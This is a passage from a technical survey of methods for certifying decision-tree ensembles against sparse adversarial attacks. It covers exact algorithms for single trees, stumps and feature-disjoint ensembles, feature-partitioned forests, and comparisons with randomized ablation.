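Constraint programming performed best overall. MaxSAT did best for random forests of moderate size with majority voting. It looks for an assignment that satisfies all the compulsory clauses of a logical formula and minimizes the total weight of the optional clauses it violates. Integer programming remained competitive for additive scoring with a moderate number of thresholds per feature, especially when the time to build the model was excluded. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) gives the same ranking. It describes the MaxSAT method of Raevskaya and Lehtonen as limited to majority voting, but Khouna and colleagues have extended it to additive scoring.

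A certifier who uses these solvers has to check the margin setting, because Khouna and colleagues require the new class to win by a small positive margin. With two classes and an odd number of equal votes, any margin up to one vote is harmless. But if the scores are real-valued, the solver would miss an attack that wins by less than the margin, which could produce a false certificate.

*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) applies a MaxSAT solver to boosted trees to find contrastive explanations, the sets of features whose change can alter the prediction. Programs of this kind often return a set from which no feature can be removed, but a certifier needs the smallest set overall. Even if no feature can be removed from a set of five, an entirely different set of two might also alter the prediction.

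The same paper also certifies inputs using abductive explanations, which are minimal sets of features whose current values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. If an input has b + 1 abductive explanations and no two share a feature, an attacker who can change only b features must leave at least one explanation untouched, so the prediction cannot change. The test is sound but incomplete, because an input can be robust without having b + 1 such explanations.

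*Counterfactual Maps* (2026) instead does most of its computation in advance. It converts the ensemble into a list of boxes, each with a single predicted class, and builds an index for finding the nearest box of another class. For a sparse attacker, the distance to a box is the number of features whose values lie outside the box's range. A complete list of boxes would therefore also give the smallest sparse attack, but the list can be very long for a large forest.

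Some widely used solvers would need changes before they could certify against sparse attacks. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) introduced Veritas, whose robustness check supports only L∞ attacks. Veritas picks one leaf from each tree in turn, makes sure that some input can reach all the chosen leaves, and keeps an upper bound on the score that the remaining trees could still produce. If this bound rules out the wrong class, the input is safe even if the search is unfinished. Veritas also accepts other constraints. One experiment limited the number of words it could add to a video's title and description to increase the video's predicted views. One could enforce a sparse budget similarly, by rejecting any choice of leaves that requires more than b features of x to change. Adding more leaves cannot reduce that number, so this would not discard any attack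 within the budget.

Other tools allow unlimited changes, but only to features the user names in advance. Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, ask whether any two inputs that differ only in those features can get different predictions. Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, answer the same question with an improved version of the integer programme above. In 1,290 tests, each limited to one hour, their solver never timed out, whereas the original programme timed out 153 times and Ahmad and colleagues' solver 205 times.

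If the answer is no, every input is safe from changes to the named features. But the answer is yes if even one input's prediction depends on them, however unrealistic that input is, so a yes doesn't establish whether a particular record is safe. One of the improvements is still useful for certifying single inputs. If the path to a leaf tests none of the named features, changing them can't affect whether the input reaches that leaf. A certifier that checks one set of features at a time can therefore fix the variables of all such leaves in advance.

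Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, estimate how many regions of the input space are sensitive to the named features. Their tool limits the Hamming distance between two inputs after replacing each feature with one yes-or-no variable per threshold. Moving one feature past three thresholds therefore counts as three changes, where an L0 budget would count one. Dedicated solvers for sparse attacks on neural networks exist, including Calzone, CoVerD and *FocusBranch* (2026), but they do not handle trees.

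## Models that can be certified exactly in reasonable time

Exact search is slow on ordinary forests because changing one feature can affect many trees, helping the attacker in some and hurting them in others. Single trees, ensembles of stumps, and ensembles whose trees share no features avoid this difficulty, so a certifier can find the strongest sparse attack on them with one pass through the model and either a sort or a small table.

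### A single tree

Each leaf of a decision tree has a box, the set of inputs that reach it. The box consists of one interval (l_f, r_f] per feature, and every test on the way to the leaf narrows one of these intervals. To move an input x to a particular leaf, the attacker needs to change only the features whose values lie outside their intervals. The number of these features is the L0 distance from x to the leaf. Wang and colleagues compute this distance for every leaf. The input is certified for budget b exactly when every leaf that predicts a different class is more than b changes away.

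The program has to count the features that must change, not the failed tests. If x_f is 2 and the path to a leaf requires both x_f > 5 and x_f > 8, a single change to x_f satisfies both. The program should also skip any leaf whose path contains contradictory tests, since no input can reach it.

The tree in an earlier example tests A, tests B only if A is raised, and is wrong only if both are raised. The path of x tests only A, so the cover method assumes one change is enough to make the tree wrong. But the leaf distance is 2, which certifies the tree for b = 1.

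The method of Wang and colleagues takes O(dn) steps for a tree with d features and n leaves. In their 2023 paper on verifiable learning, Calzavara and colleagues reduce this to O(n) by walking through the tree once with a single box and a running count. Each step down the tree changes only one interval, so the program can update the count immediately. For L0 attacks the count never falls on the way down, because the intervals only shrink, so the program can abandon a branch as soon as the count exceeds b.

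The two papers' formulas differ when a feature value lies exactly on a threshold. If x_f equals v, the input passes the test x_f ≤ v, and the attacker must change x_f to make it fail. Wang and colleagues' distance formula counts this change as zero, while the formula in the 2023 paper correctly counts it as one. Counting it as zero is harmless for norms that measure the size of a change, since the change can be arbitrarily small, but for L0 it can prevent a robust input from being certified.

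### Ensembles of stumps

A stump tests only one feature, so the total score of a stump ensemble splits into one part per feature:

F(x) = g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d).

Here g_f is the sum of all stumps that test feature f. It is constant between thresholds, so it takes only a few values. Suppose the ensemble predicts +1. The largest drop in score that the attacker can cause by changing f is

c_f = g_f(x_f) − min g_f(v),

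where the minimum runs over all values v. Changing one feature has no effect on the drop available from another, and every change costs the same. The attacker's best choice is therefore the b features with the largest drops, and the lowest score within the budget is exactly F(x) minus the sum of those drops. If the prediction is −1, the certifier adds up the largest rises instead.

For T stumps, Wang and colleagues' method takes O(T + d log d) steps once the thresholds are sorted. Their printed formula for the values of g_f mistakenly swaps the left and right leaves. A stump whose threshold lies below x_f should contribute its right leaf.

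For example, a spam filter could have five stumps, two that test the number of links and one for each of the other three features. The filter labels a message as spam if the sum of the stumps' outputs is positive.

| Feature | Value | Score by interval | Present score | Lowest score | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links | 1 | 0.3 up to 3; 0.8 from 4 to 10; −0.2 above 10 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
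| Age of account in days | 12 | 0.8 up to 30; −0.3 above 30 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 1.1 |
| Capital letters | 40% | −0.1 up to 20%; 0.3 above 20% | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Words | 60 | 0.3 up to 100; 0 above 100 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

The message scores 1.7. The spammer can lower the score to 0.6 with one change and to 1.7 − 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.1 with two, so the message has a certificate for b = 1 and b = 2. A third change, to the capital letters, lowers the score to −0.3, and the message gets through.

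The cover method certifies this message only for b = 1. The two link stumps have thresholds at 3 and 10. With one link, the first gives −0.2 and the second gives 0.5. Above 10 links, the second falls to −0.5, and the cover method counts the full drop of 1.0. But a message with more than 10 links also has more than 3, which raises the first stump from −0.2 to 0.3 and cancels half the drop. For b = 2, the cover method allows a total drop of 2.1, which exceeds the score of 1.7, so it can't certify the message. It can overcount in the same way for a majority vote, so the cover bound can be loose even for stumps, whose sets don't overlap.

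The exact method also works for majority voting, with scores of +1 and −1, and for deeper trees if each tests only one feature.

### Why counting changes is easier than measuring them

Wang and colleagues prove hardness for stumps by a reduction from the knapsack problem, the problem of deciding whether any set of items within a weight limit reaches a given total value. The proof covers only Lp norms with p strictly between zero and infinity. Each item becomes a stump on its own feature. The item's value becomes the drop in score when the feature crosses the stump's threshold, and its weight determines how far the feature must move to cross it.

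Suppose three stumps have thresholds at distances 3, 2 and 2 from the input, and crossing them lowers the score by 5, 3 and 3 respectively. An L1 attacker who can move the features by a total of 4 lowers the score by only 5 if they take the largest drop first, because the remaining distance of 1 is too short to cross another threshold. Crossing the other two thresholds instead lowers it by 6. With many stumps of different distances and drops, no known fast method always finds the best combination.

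An L0 attacker can cross any threshold with one change, however far away the threshold is. With two changes allowed, the attacker picks the two largest drops, which total 8. An L∞ attacker's choice is also easy, because moving one feature doesn't limit how far the others can move.

### Majority votes of trees that share no features

Trees with several features can also be easy to certify if no feature appears in more than one tree. For each tree t that is correct on x, let c_t be the smallest number of features that the attacker must change to make it wrong. The single-tree method computes c_t, which is infinite if every leaf has the correct class. The input has a certificate exactly when the δ smallest values of c_t add up to more than b, where δ is the deficit.

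If the sum is at most b, the attacker can combine the smallest sets of changes that turn those δ trees wrong, because the trees use different features. These changes affect no other tree, so the trees that were already wrong stay wrong and the prediction flips. Conversely, any successful attack must turn at least δ correct trees wrong. Each such tree t requires changes to at least c_t of its own features, and no change counts towards two trees, so the attack needs at least as many changes as the sum of the δ smallest values of c_t.

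For example, suppose one of seven trees is already wrong, so δ = 3. Of the other six, five need 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 feature changes to become wrong, and the sixth can't be made wrong. The three smallest numbers add up to 4, so the input is certified for budgets up to 3. The cover method certifies it only up to 2, because it assumes a single change is enough for each tree.

The whole procedure takes O(N + m log m) steps for m trees with N nodes in total. Calzavara and colleagues' 2023 paper gives an equivalent algorithm that assigns a cost of zero to trees that are already wrong and adds up the (m + 1)/2 smallest costs. The pseudocode starts this sum at index 0, although its list of trees starts at 1. A programmer who copied these limits into a language that indexes from zero would include one tree too many, which could produce false certificates.

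### What "large-spread" means for sparse attacks

The 2023 paper's algorithm is for models that it calls large-spread ensembles. An ensemble is large-spread if any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than 2b apart, where b is the attacker's budget and distance is measured in the attacker's norm. For example, thresholds at 12 and 17 are far enough apart for an L∞ attacker who can move a feature by 2. No starting value is within 2 of both thresholds, so the attacker can use the feature against at most one of the two trees.

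For L0, the distance between two numbers is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they are not, so it never exceeds 2b when b is at least 1. A large-spread ensemble for sparse attacks is therefore one in which no two trees share a feature. This restriction makes sense because a sparse attacker can move a value past any number of thresholds in a single change.

Calzavara and colleagues prove that finding a large-spread subset of a given size in an ordinary forest is NP-hard, so obtaining such an ensemble by deleting trees is hard in general. Their proof again uses the problem of finding a group of mutual friends. Each person becomes a tree, and each pair of people who are not friends becomes a feature that only their two trees test. A group of trees in which no two share a feature then corresponds to a group of mutual friends. The printed proof assumes an attacker with a budget of zero, but it works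 for any L0 budget.

Deleting trees also worked badly in practice. In the random forests the researchers trained, every pair of trees broke the large-spread condition, so each pair shared at least one feature. The researchers' training program therefore also moves thresholds apart. This helps against attacks of limited size but not against a sparse attacker, where the only thing that helps is giving the trees separate features.

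The experiments on large-spread forests cover L∞, L1 and L2 attacks but not L0. One compared a large-spread forest with an ordinary one, each with 101 trees, on the handwritten digits 2 and 6. The verifier CARVE reached a decision on all of the roughly 4,200 test images for the large-spread forest in 129 seconds. For the ordinary forest, the existing verifier SILVA took 14,448 seconds and left 190 images undecided, with limits of 60 seconds and 64 GB of memory per image. Both forests had an accuracy of 0.99. Under L∞ attack, accuracy was 0.94 for the large-spread forest and between 0.62 and 0.72 for the ordinary one.

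The restriction reduced accuracy more on other data. For the largest attacks, accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.88 on a malware data set and from 0.94 to 0.85 on web spam. These forests could still reuse a feature if the thresholds were far enough apart, but a forest for sparse attacks cannot, so its accuracy may fall further. Certification should be just as fast, because the algorithm is the same for every norm.

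### Additive scores and the knapsack table

When trees without shared features add their scores, the attacker has to divide the budget of changes among them, and sorting is no longer enough to find the best division. One tree's score might fall by 0.5 after one change and 1.4 after two, while another's falls by 0.7 after one. This is a knapsack problem in which each leaf is an item, its weight is the number of changes needed to reach it, its value is the resulting drop in score, and the attacker may choose at most one leaf per tree.

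*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* uses dynamic programming to compute the largest drop that the attacker can cause, adding one tree at a time. Let M[i, q] be the largest drop in the first i trees with at most q changes. With no trees, the drop is zero. For each new tree, the attacker either leaves it alone, which gives M[i − 1, q], or moves x to a leaf that requires c changes and causes a drop of g, which gives M[i − 1, q − c] + g. M[i, q] is the largest of these values.

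Suppose that an ensemble of three trees gives x a score of 1.9:

| Trees considered | One change | Two changes | Three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree 1, which loses 0.5 for one change or 1.4 for two | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Also tree 2, which loses 0.6 for one change | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Also tree 3, which loses 0.7 for one change or 0.9 for two | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

The last row shows that the input has a certificate for b = 1 and b = 2 but not for b = 3. An attacker who always made the best single change would lower the score by 0.7, then 0.6, then 0.5. The total of 1.8 leaves the score just above zero. Using two changes on tree 1 and one on tree 3 lowers it by 2.1, which flips the prediction.

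The program processes each leaf at most once for every budget up to b, so filling the table takes on the order of b·N steps. The budget never needs to exceed the number of features tested, which is below N, so the running time is polynomial. The claim in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* that the problem is NP-hard for L0 attacks therefore cannot hold unless P equals NP. The preprint gives the flawed proof in the main text. The version published at the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy moves it to an appendix but leaves the theorem and the construction for L0 unchanged.

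### Accuracy and speed of boosted ensembles without shared features

The training program in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* extends LightGBM, a widely used library for boosted trees. Once a tree uses a threshold, the program prevents later trees from using any threshold on the same feature that would break the large-spread condition. For L0, later trees cannot use that feature at all, so there can be no more trees than features. The L0 condition is the same for every budget of at least one, so the same ensemble works for all of them.

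The table compares these ensembles with the ordinary ones described earlier, which a general-purpose solver checked against L0 attacks. It gives a range where the solver left some inputs undecided.

| Data set | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, no shared features | Under attack, ordinary (b = 1, 2, 3) | Under attack, no shared features (b = 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and dresses | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.94, 0.90, 0.86 | 0.96, 0.90, 0.85 |
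| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.56–0.98, 0.46–0.88, 0.23–0.65 | 0.99, 0.98, 0.96 |
| Web spam | 0.99 | 0.96 | unknown | 0.91, 0.86, 0.79 |

Preventing trees from sharing features lowered accuracy by at most three percentage points. It made the model much more robust on the digit images for b = 3, but made little difference on the clothing images. The web spam data set has 254 features and the two image data sets have 784 each. With only 15 or 30 features, the restriction would allow far fewer trees, and accuracy could fall further.

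The paper also reports total running times for 500 inputs. For the ensembles without shared features, the knapsack method took one second on each image data set and two seconds on web spam. On ordinary ensembles with the same numbers of trees and nodes, the solver took 23 and 902 seconds respectively. The web spam time averages 1.8 seconds per input, whereas the solver ran out of time on most inputs for the most accurate ordinary ensemble. Much of that difficulty therefore seems to have come from the ensemble's size, and forbidding shared features helps partly because it keeps ensembles small.

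### Sharing some features

Trees can share features that the attacker can't change and still be certified exactly in reasonable time. These features keep their present values, so an attack can't affect several trees through them. The certifier treats any leaf that requires changing such a feature as unreachable and otherwise proceeds as before.

*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* applies this idea to two Twitter datasets, one for detecting spam accounts and one for detecting spam links. Earlier work had identified 8 of the 15 account features and 4 of the 25 link features as easy for a spammer to change. One of the properties tested limits how far changing a single one of these features can lower the spam score. When no two trees used the same easy-to-change feature, accuracy was 0.94 for accounts, 0.01 below an ordinary ensemble, and 0.99 for links, the same as an ordinary ensemble. All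 test records had the property, and checking them took one second for 4,000 accounts and eight seconds for about 63,000 links.

That result is weaker than a certificate for every record, because a record can have the property and still change class. The limit allows the log-odds of spam to fall by 3.89, which is enough to lower a record's probability of spam from 90% to about 16%. The same algorithm could check whether the class changes, but the paper does not report this for the Twitter data.

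A certifier can also handle trees that share some of the features the attacker controls. Two trees belong to the same group if they share such a feature, either directly or through a chain of other trees. No two groups then share such a feature, so exact search can find the largest drop in score for each group separately, for every number of changes up to b. A knapsack table combines the groups by trying every way to divide the budget among them. This method covers both stumps, where each group has one feature, and trees without shared features, where each group has one tree. It is practical only if the groups are small, and in an ordinary random forest most trees are likely to end up in a single group.

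### Smoothed stumps

*(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) certifies a different kind of stump model. Smoothing replaces a model's prediction on x with the class it predicts most often when random noise shifts x. If one class wins by a wide margin, small changes to x cannot change the smoothed prediction. Most smoothing methods estimate the margin from samples, often 100,000 per input, so their certificates have a small chance of error.

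Horváth and colleagues can calculate the margin exactly for stumps. The noise shifts each feature independently, so a program can build a table of the probability of every possible total score, one feature at a time. To keep the table small, they round the leaf values to a grid, typically with 100 steps. The certificate applies to the rounded model, which also makes the predictions.

These certificates cover limited L1 or L2 changes to numerical features. The method adds no noise to categorical features, such as country or account type. Instead, it sums their largest effects, as in Wang and colleagues' rule for stumps, and shifts the distribution of scores by the total. A single certificate can therefore cover any change to two categorical features together with small changes to all the numerical ones, but not an arbitrary change to even one numerical feature.

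Where it applies, the method is fast and much stronger than earlier ones. It certified 89.6% of test images of the digits 2 and 6 against L2 changes of up to 0.8, compared with 23.0% for Wang and colleagues' method. It took around 1.2 seconds to run on about 2,000 images with more than 500 stumps. However, certification against a sparse attacker who can change numerical features requires ordinary stumps and the sum of the b largest drops.

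The table below lists the time needed to certify one input for each model. N is the number of nodes, m the number of trees, T the number of stumps, d the number of features and s the number of grid steps.

| Model | Method | Cost | Exact for sparse attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | Count the features outside each leaf's box | O(N) | Yes |
| Stumps | Add up the b largest drops in score | O(T + d log d), with thresholds sorted | Yes |
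| Majority vote, no shared features | Add up the δ smallest costs | O(N + m log m) | Yes |
| Additive scores, no shared features | Fill in a knapsack table | O(b·N) | Yes |
| Small groups of trees with shared features | Search each group, then combine them in a table | Depends on the largest group | Yes |
| Smoothed stumps | Tabulate score probabilities and add the largest categorical effects | O(T²·s) | Only for changes to categorical features |

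## Training forests that are easier to certify

Ensembles whose trees share no features are quick to certify, but they can't have more trees than features. A looser rule lets a feature appear in many trees but limits the share of the forest that any b features can affect. Calzavara and colleagues use this rule to train Feature Partitioned Forests. Most of the figures given earlier for the cover bounds and the cascade come from these forests.

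### One tree per group of features

For a budget b, the training program splits the features at random into 2b + 1 groups of nearly equal size and trains one tree on each group, using only that group's features. It does this for r rounds, with a new random split each time, which gives r(2b + 1) trees. With b = 1 and six features A to F, the first round might use the groups {A, D}, {B, F} and {C, E}, and the second {A, B}, {C, D} and {E, F}.

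Some splits leave several trees without useful features. The program therefore keeps a round only if the majority vote of its trees is more accurate on the training data than always guessing the most common class. Otherwise it draws another split.

Within a round, each feature belongs to exactly one group, so changing b features can affect at most b of the round's trees. Over r rounds, the attacker can affect at most rb trees. At least r(b + 1) trees, a majority, give the same output as before.

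### Unaffected trees can still be wrong

Calzavara and colleagues call a forest robust if a majority of its trees keep their outputs under every attack within the budget. This doesn't guarantee that the forest's prediction stays the same. Suppose three trees vote 2 to 1 for the correct class and the attacker changes one of the two correct votes. Two of the three trees have kept their outputs, but the vote is now 2 to 1 for the wrong class.

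A guarantee for the prediction must also count the trees that are wrong before the attack. Let w be their number, and let k be the attacker's budget, which may differ from the budget b used in training. After the attack, at most w + rk trees are wrong. To change the prediction, at least half of the r(2b + 1) trees must be wrong, which is rb + r/2. The prediction is therefore safe if

w < r(b − k) + r/2.

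For k = b, this becomes w < r/2. Since w is a whole number, the condition is the same as w < ⌈r/2⌉, the form that Calzavara and colleagues give.

With b = 5 and r = 27, the forest has 297 trees. An attacker with a budget of 5 can affect at most 135 of them and needs 149 wrong votes. If 13 trees are already wrong, the attacker can reach at most 148 wrong votes, so the prediction is safe. If 14 are already wrong, the limit is 149, and a successful attack may or may not exist.

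Thirteen trees are only 4.4% of the forest, so this guarantee requires the trees to be almost unanimous. The forest can have many more wrong trees when k is smaller than b, for example up to 67 against three changes. A forest trained for b = 3 with 42 rounds has almost as many trees, 294, but can have only 20 wrong ones. The tolerated share of wrong trees is roughly (b − k + ½)/(2b + 1), which grows with b. This helps explain why the best value of b in the 2021 experiments was always larger than the attacker's actual budget.

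The certifier can apply this test by counting votes, without building any covering sets. But the fast bound certifies every input that the test certifies, and sometimes more. A direction set never contains more than r trees, so the sizes of the k largest sets add up to at most rk. The sum is often smaller, because the path of x may not test every feature in a tree's group.

### One vote or a vote of votes

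The forest can combine its trees in two ways. In the flat version, all r(2b + 1) trees vote together. In the hierarchical version, the trees in each round vote first, and then the r rounds vote. An attacker can overturn the hierarchical vote with fewer wrong trees if they are spread across the rounds in the right way. With r = 3 and b = 1, there are nine trees, and the attacker needs five wrong trees to overturn the flat vote but only four to overturn the hierarchical vote, two in each of two rounds.

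The deficit δ for a flat vote is therefore not a sound test for the hierarchical version. Suppose one tree in round 1 and one in round 2 already misclassify x. An attacker with a budget of 1 changes a feature that one correct tree in each of these rounds tests on the path of x. The round 3 tree that may use this feature doesn't test it on the path of x.

| | Round 1 (correct–wrong) | Round 2 | Round 3 | Flat vote | Vote of votes |
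|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 2–1 | 2–1 | 3–0 | 7–2 | 3–0 |
| After the attack | 1–2 | 1–2 | 3–0 | 5–4 | 1–2 |

The flat deficit is 5 − 2 = 3, and the largest direction set has two trees, so a program that used this deficit would certify the input. The certificate would be correct for the flat vote but wrong for the vote of votes.

Calzavara and colleagues define their bounds only with the flat deficit, but they also publish bounds for hierarchical forests without explaining how they computed them. They must have used another rule for the fast bound, the exhaustive bound or both. With a flat deficit, the two bounds always agree for k = 1, but for the hierarchical forest with b = 1, the published values for k = 1 are 0.895 and 0.868, or 102 and 99 of the 114 test records. None of the published bounds exceeds the exact accuracy under attack. This is necessary for the bounds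 to be sound, but it doesn't prove that every individual certificate was valid.

To get a sound deficit for the vote of votes, the certifier counts how many more trees must turn wrong to overturn each round that is currently correct. The deficit is the sum of the ρ smallest counts, where ρ is the number of these rounds the attacker has to overturn. In the example, the counts are 1, 1 and 2, and the attacker needs two rounds, so the deficit is 2. The largest set also has two trees, so the program correctly withholds the certificate. The fast and exhaustive bounds work with this deficit as they do with the flat one.

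Hierarchical voting also allows a test that checks whether changes to a tree's features can flip its vote. The trees within a round share no features, so the exact method for such ensembles gives the fewest changes that can overturn each round. If more than half of the rounds can't be overturned with k or fewer changes, the prediction is certified for k. This test takes polynomial time and can succeed even when k exceeds b. It is incomplete because it allows the attacker to use different changes in different rounds. Calzavara and colleagues did not try it.

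The two ways of voting were about equally accurate when the researchers tuned the settings of each. The largest difference was 0.028, or one test record, on the wine data. With untuned settings, the gap could be much larger. On the breast cancer data with b = 1 and 30 rounds, accuracy against two changes was 0.719 for the flat vote and 0.421 for the hierarchical vote. A simulation in the same paper had favoured the hierarchical vote by up to 10%, but it assumed that the attacker picks features at random and that trees make mistakes independently. Real trees tend to fail together on difficult records, which may be why the advantage disappeared.

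### Accuracy on three data sets

Calzavara and colleagues compared their forests with three other kinds of ensemble, each with about 300 trees. The first was the ordinary random forest. The second used random subspaces, where each tree is trained on its own random selection of features and the selections may overlap. The third consisted of robust trees, in which each test is chosen for its accuracy under attack. They tuned every method separately for each budget k on validation data and computed accuracy under attack by brute force. The table gives accuracy without an attack, then with one, using the flat vote for the partitioned forests.

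| Data set and budget | Partitioned forest | Random subspaces | Random forest | Robust trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, k = 1 | 0.972 → 0.861 | 0.944 → 0.833 | 0.944 → 0.833 | 0.738 → 0.738 |
| Wine, k = 2 | 0.889 → 0.750 | 0.972 → 0.722 | 1.000 → 0.389 | 0.738 → 0.738 |
| Wine, k = 3 | 0.889 → 0.611 | 0.944 → 0.444 | 1.000 → 0.000 | 0.738 → 0.738 |
| Breast cancer, k = 1 | 0.939 → 0.912 | 0.956 → 0.912 | 0.930 → 0.877 | 0.923 → 0.562 |
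| Breast cancer, k = 2 | 0.930 → 0.851 | 0.956 → 0.833 | 0.947 → 0.842 | 0.923 → 0.505 |
| Breast cancer, k = 3 | 0.930 → 0.816 | 0.956 → 0.658 | 0.930 → 0.614 | 0.923 → 0.454 |
| Spam e-mail, k = 1 | 0.918 → 0.837 | 0.909 → 0.837 | 0.923 → 0.766 | 0.715 → 0.433 |
| Spam e-mail, k = 2 | 0.866 → 0.782 | 0.909 → 0.736 | 0.902 → 0.449 | 0.715 → 0.201 |

Partitioning helps most when the attacker can change more features. With three changes on the breast cancer data, the partitioned forest classifies 93 of 114 records correctly under attack, compared with 75 for random subspaces. On the spam data, which has about 920 test e-mails, it classifies about 42 more correctly than random subspaces for k = 2. The two methods tie on both data sets for k = 1. Many of the other differences are too small to mean much. The wine test set has only about 36 records, and the partitioned forest leads random subspaces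 there by one record for k = 1, one for k = 2 and six for k = 3.

On the wine data, robust trees always predict the majority class. That makes them useless as classifiers, but no attack can change their predictions, and for k = 3 they score 0.738 against the partitioned forest's 0.611. Calzavara and colleagues overlook this result when they write that their method was at least as robust as the others for every budget. They do explain that robust trees do so badly here because a sparse attacker can move a feature past any threshold, so every test looks equally unsafe during training and the program has little basis for choosing one.

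The figures for robust trees also seem to come from a different split of the data. They don't correspond to whole numbers of records out of 36 or 114, but they do fit test sets of 61 and 194, as do the results in the 2020 report by Calzavara and colleagues, which used about a third of the data for testing. The gaps on the breast cancer data are far too large for the split alone to explain, but small differences from this column are unreliable.

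A random forest's settings also affect how well it withstands attack. In the 2020 report, a random forest of 100 trees with no limit on their size fell to 0.58 on the spam data for k = 1 and to 0.18 for k = 2. The 2021 forests, which had 300 trees with at most four or eight leaves and were tuned for accuracy under attack, fell only to 0.766 and 0.449. An ordinary forest of small trees may therefore be a reasonable choice against a single change, and part of the advantage over an untuned forest comes from tuning.

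Random subspaces come close to partitioned forests because they limit the attacker in a similar way. The best setting gave each tree 20% of the features, so three changed features reach about 49% of the trees on average. In a partitioned forest with b = 5, three changed features reach at most 27%. Giving each random-subspace tree 10% of the features would lower the average to 27%, but some sets of three features would still reach more trees than that, which partitioning prevents.

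### Too few good features

A larger b leaves each tree with fewer features. The 2020 report shows the effect on the spam data, which has 57 features, with about 100 trees in each forest:

| b | Features per tree | No attack | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 11 or 12 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 8 or 9 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 6 or 7 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
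| 5 | 5 or 6 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

Accuracy without an attack drops by one or two points with each step up in b. Accuracy under attack stops improving at b = 2 when one feature is changed and at b = 4 when two are, so raising b further only makes the forest less accurate on unaltered records.

More rounds lengthen training but reduce accuracy very little. On the breast cancer data with b = 1, Calzavara and colleagues measured 0.842 accuracy against one change with a single round of three trees, and 0.921 with 15 rounds. Increasing to 30 rounds made no difference. Repeated splits help because one unlucky split can put most of the good features into a few groups.

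The number of relevant features limits how large b can usefully be. Calzavara and colleagues call a feature relevant if it is among those that account for 90% of the feature importance in a random forest. The wine data has 7 relevant features, the breast cancer data 15 and the spam data 26. Giving every tree at least one needs at least 2b + 1 relevant features, so b can be at most 3, 7 and 12 respectively. With b = 5 on the wine data, at least four of the eleven trees in each round have no relevant feature.

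Random splitting can leave some groups without a relevant feature even when there are enough for every group to have one. With b = 5, the breast cancer data has eight groups of three features and three groups of two. On average, 1.6 of these eleven groups contain no relevant feature. Trees trained on those groups may still be useful, because a feature with low importance can carry much of the same information as an important one, but they are more likely to predict the wrong class and so reduce the margin.

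Whatever the training method, two records of different classes can both be correctly classified and safe only if they differ in more than 2b features. Suppose they differ in at most 2b. An attacker can change up to b of these features in the first record to match the second, and the rest in the second to match the first. The altered records are identical, so the model gives them the same class and is wrong about at least one. If the data has no more than 2b features, this applies to every pair of records from different classes. All the correct and safe records must then belong to a single class, so always predicting the majority class is the best possible defence.

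### Covering changes to the training data

Feature partition aggregation, which Hammoudeh and Lowd published at the AAAI conference in 2024, applies partitioning to any kind of model. It splits the features once into T groups, trains one submodel on each group, and has the submodels vote. A submodel can be a neural network or an entire boosted ensemble.

The guarantee also covers an attacker who changes features in the training data. Each submodel is trained only on its own columns and the labels, so corrupting one column in every training record still affects only one submodel. This fits the earlier sensor example, where an attacker who controls a sensor may have started falsifying its readings before training. A feature that the attacker changes in both the training data and the input counts only once.

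Let the winning class have c₁ votes and the runner-up c₂. Each changed feature can move at most one vote, which reduces the lead by at most two. The prediction therefore holds for any change to at most

⌊(c₁ − c₂ − t)/2⌋

features, where t is 1 if the runner-up wins ties and 0 otherwise. With 21 submodels and a vote of 14 to 5, the lead is 9 and the guarantee covers four features. After four switches the vote is 10 to 9. If every submodel is a single tree and there are two classes, this is a Feature Partitioned Forest with one round. With 2b + 1 trees, of which w are wrong, the formula gives b − w, which agrees with the counting rule above.

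With more than two classes, a run-off can make use of votes for classes outside the top two. The two classes with the most votes enter a second round, where each submodel votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. Hammoudeh and Lowd give an example with four submodels, where class 0 gets two votes and classes 1 and 2 get one each. This one-vote lead gives no guarantee. In the run-off between classes 0 and 1, the submodel that voted for class 2 now votes for class 0, which wins by 3 to 1. After also checking whether an attacker could push class 0 out of the top two, Hammoudeh and Lowd can guarantee the prediction against one changed feature.

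The protection against changed training data requires deterministic training and correct labels. Every submodel uses the same labels, so one false label could affect them all. Hammoudeh and Lowd also describe a version that gives each submodel the labels of a different part of the training records. One false label then affects only one submodel, but each submodel has fewer labels to learn from.

Feature Partitioned Forests don't automatically have this protection, because a corrupted column can change whether a round passes the acceptance test, and so which trees enter the forest. Without the acceptance test, and with splits fixed in advance, each feature influences at most r trees, so the counting rule also covers training changes. The path-based covering sets still don't account for training changes, because changing a feature's training values may give the tree different tests, even if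 the original path of x never tested that feature.

### Comparison with randomized ablation

Levine and Feizi introduced randomized ablation, the masking defence from the first section, and Jia and colleagues later improved it. The defence classifies up to 100,000 copies of an input, each showing only a few randomly chosen features, and predicts the most common answer. An attacker who changes a few features affects only the copies that show at least one of them. The guarantee has a small chance of error and covers changes to the input but not to the training data.

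Hammoudeh and Lowd compared the two methods on two image datasets, CIFAR10 (small colour photographs) and MNIST, and two tabular datasets, Weather (predicting a temperature to within 3°C) and Ames (predicting a house price to within 15%). The table below shows the largest number of changed features for which each method could certify at least half of all test inputs as correct. It also shows the accuracy without an attack when both methods are set to match ablation's best result, and the average time to certify one prediction.

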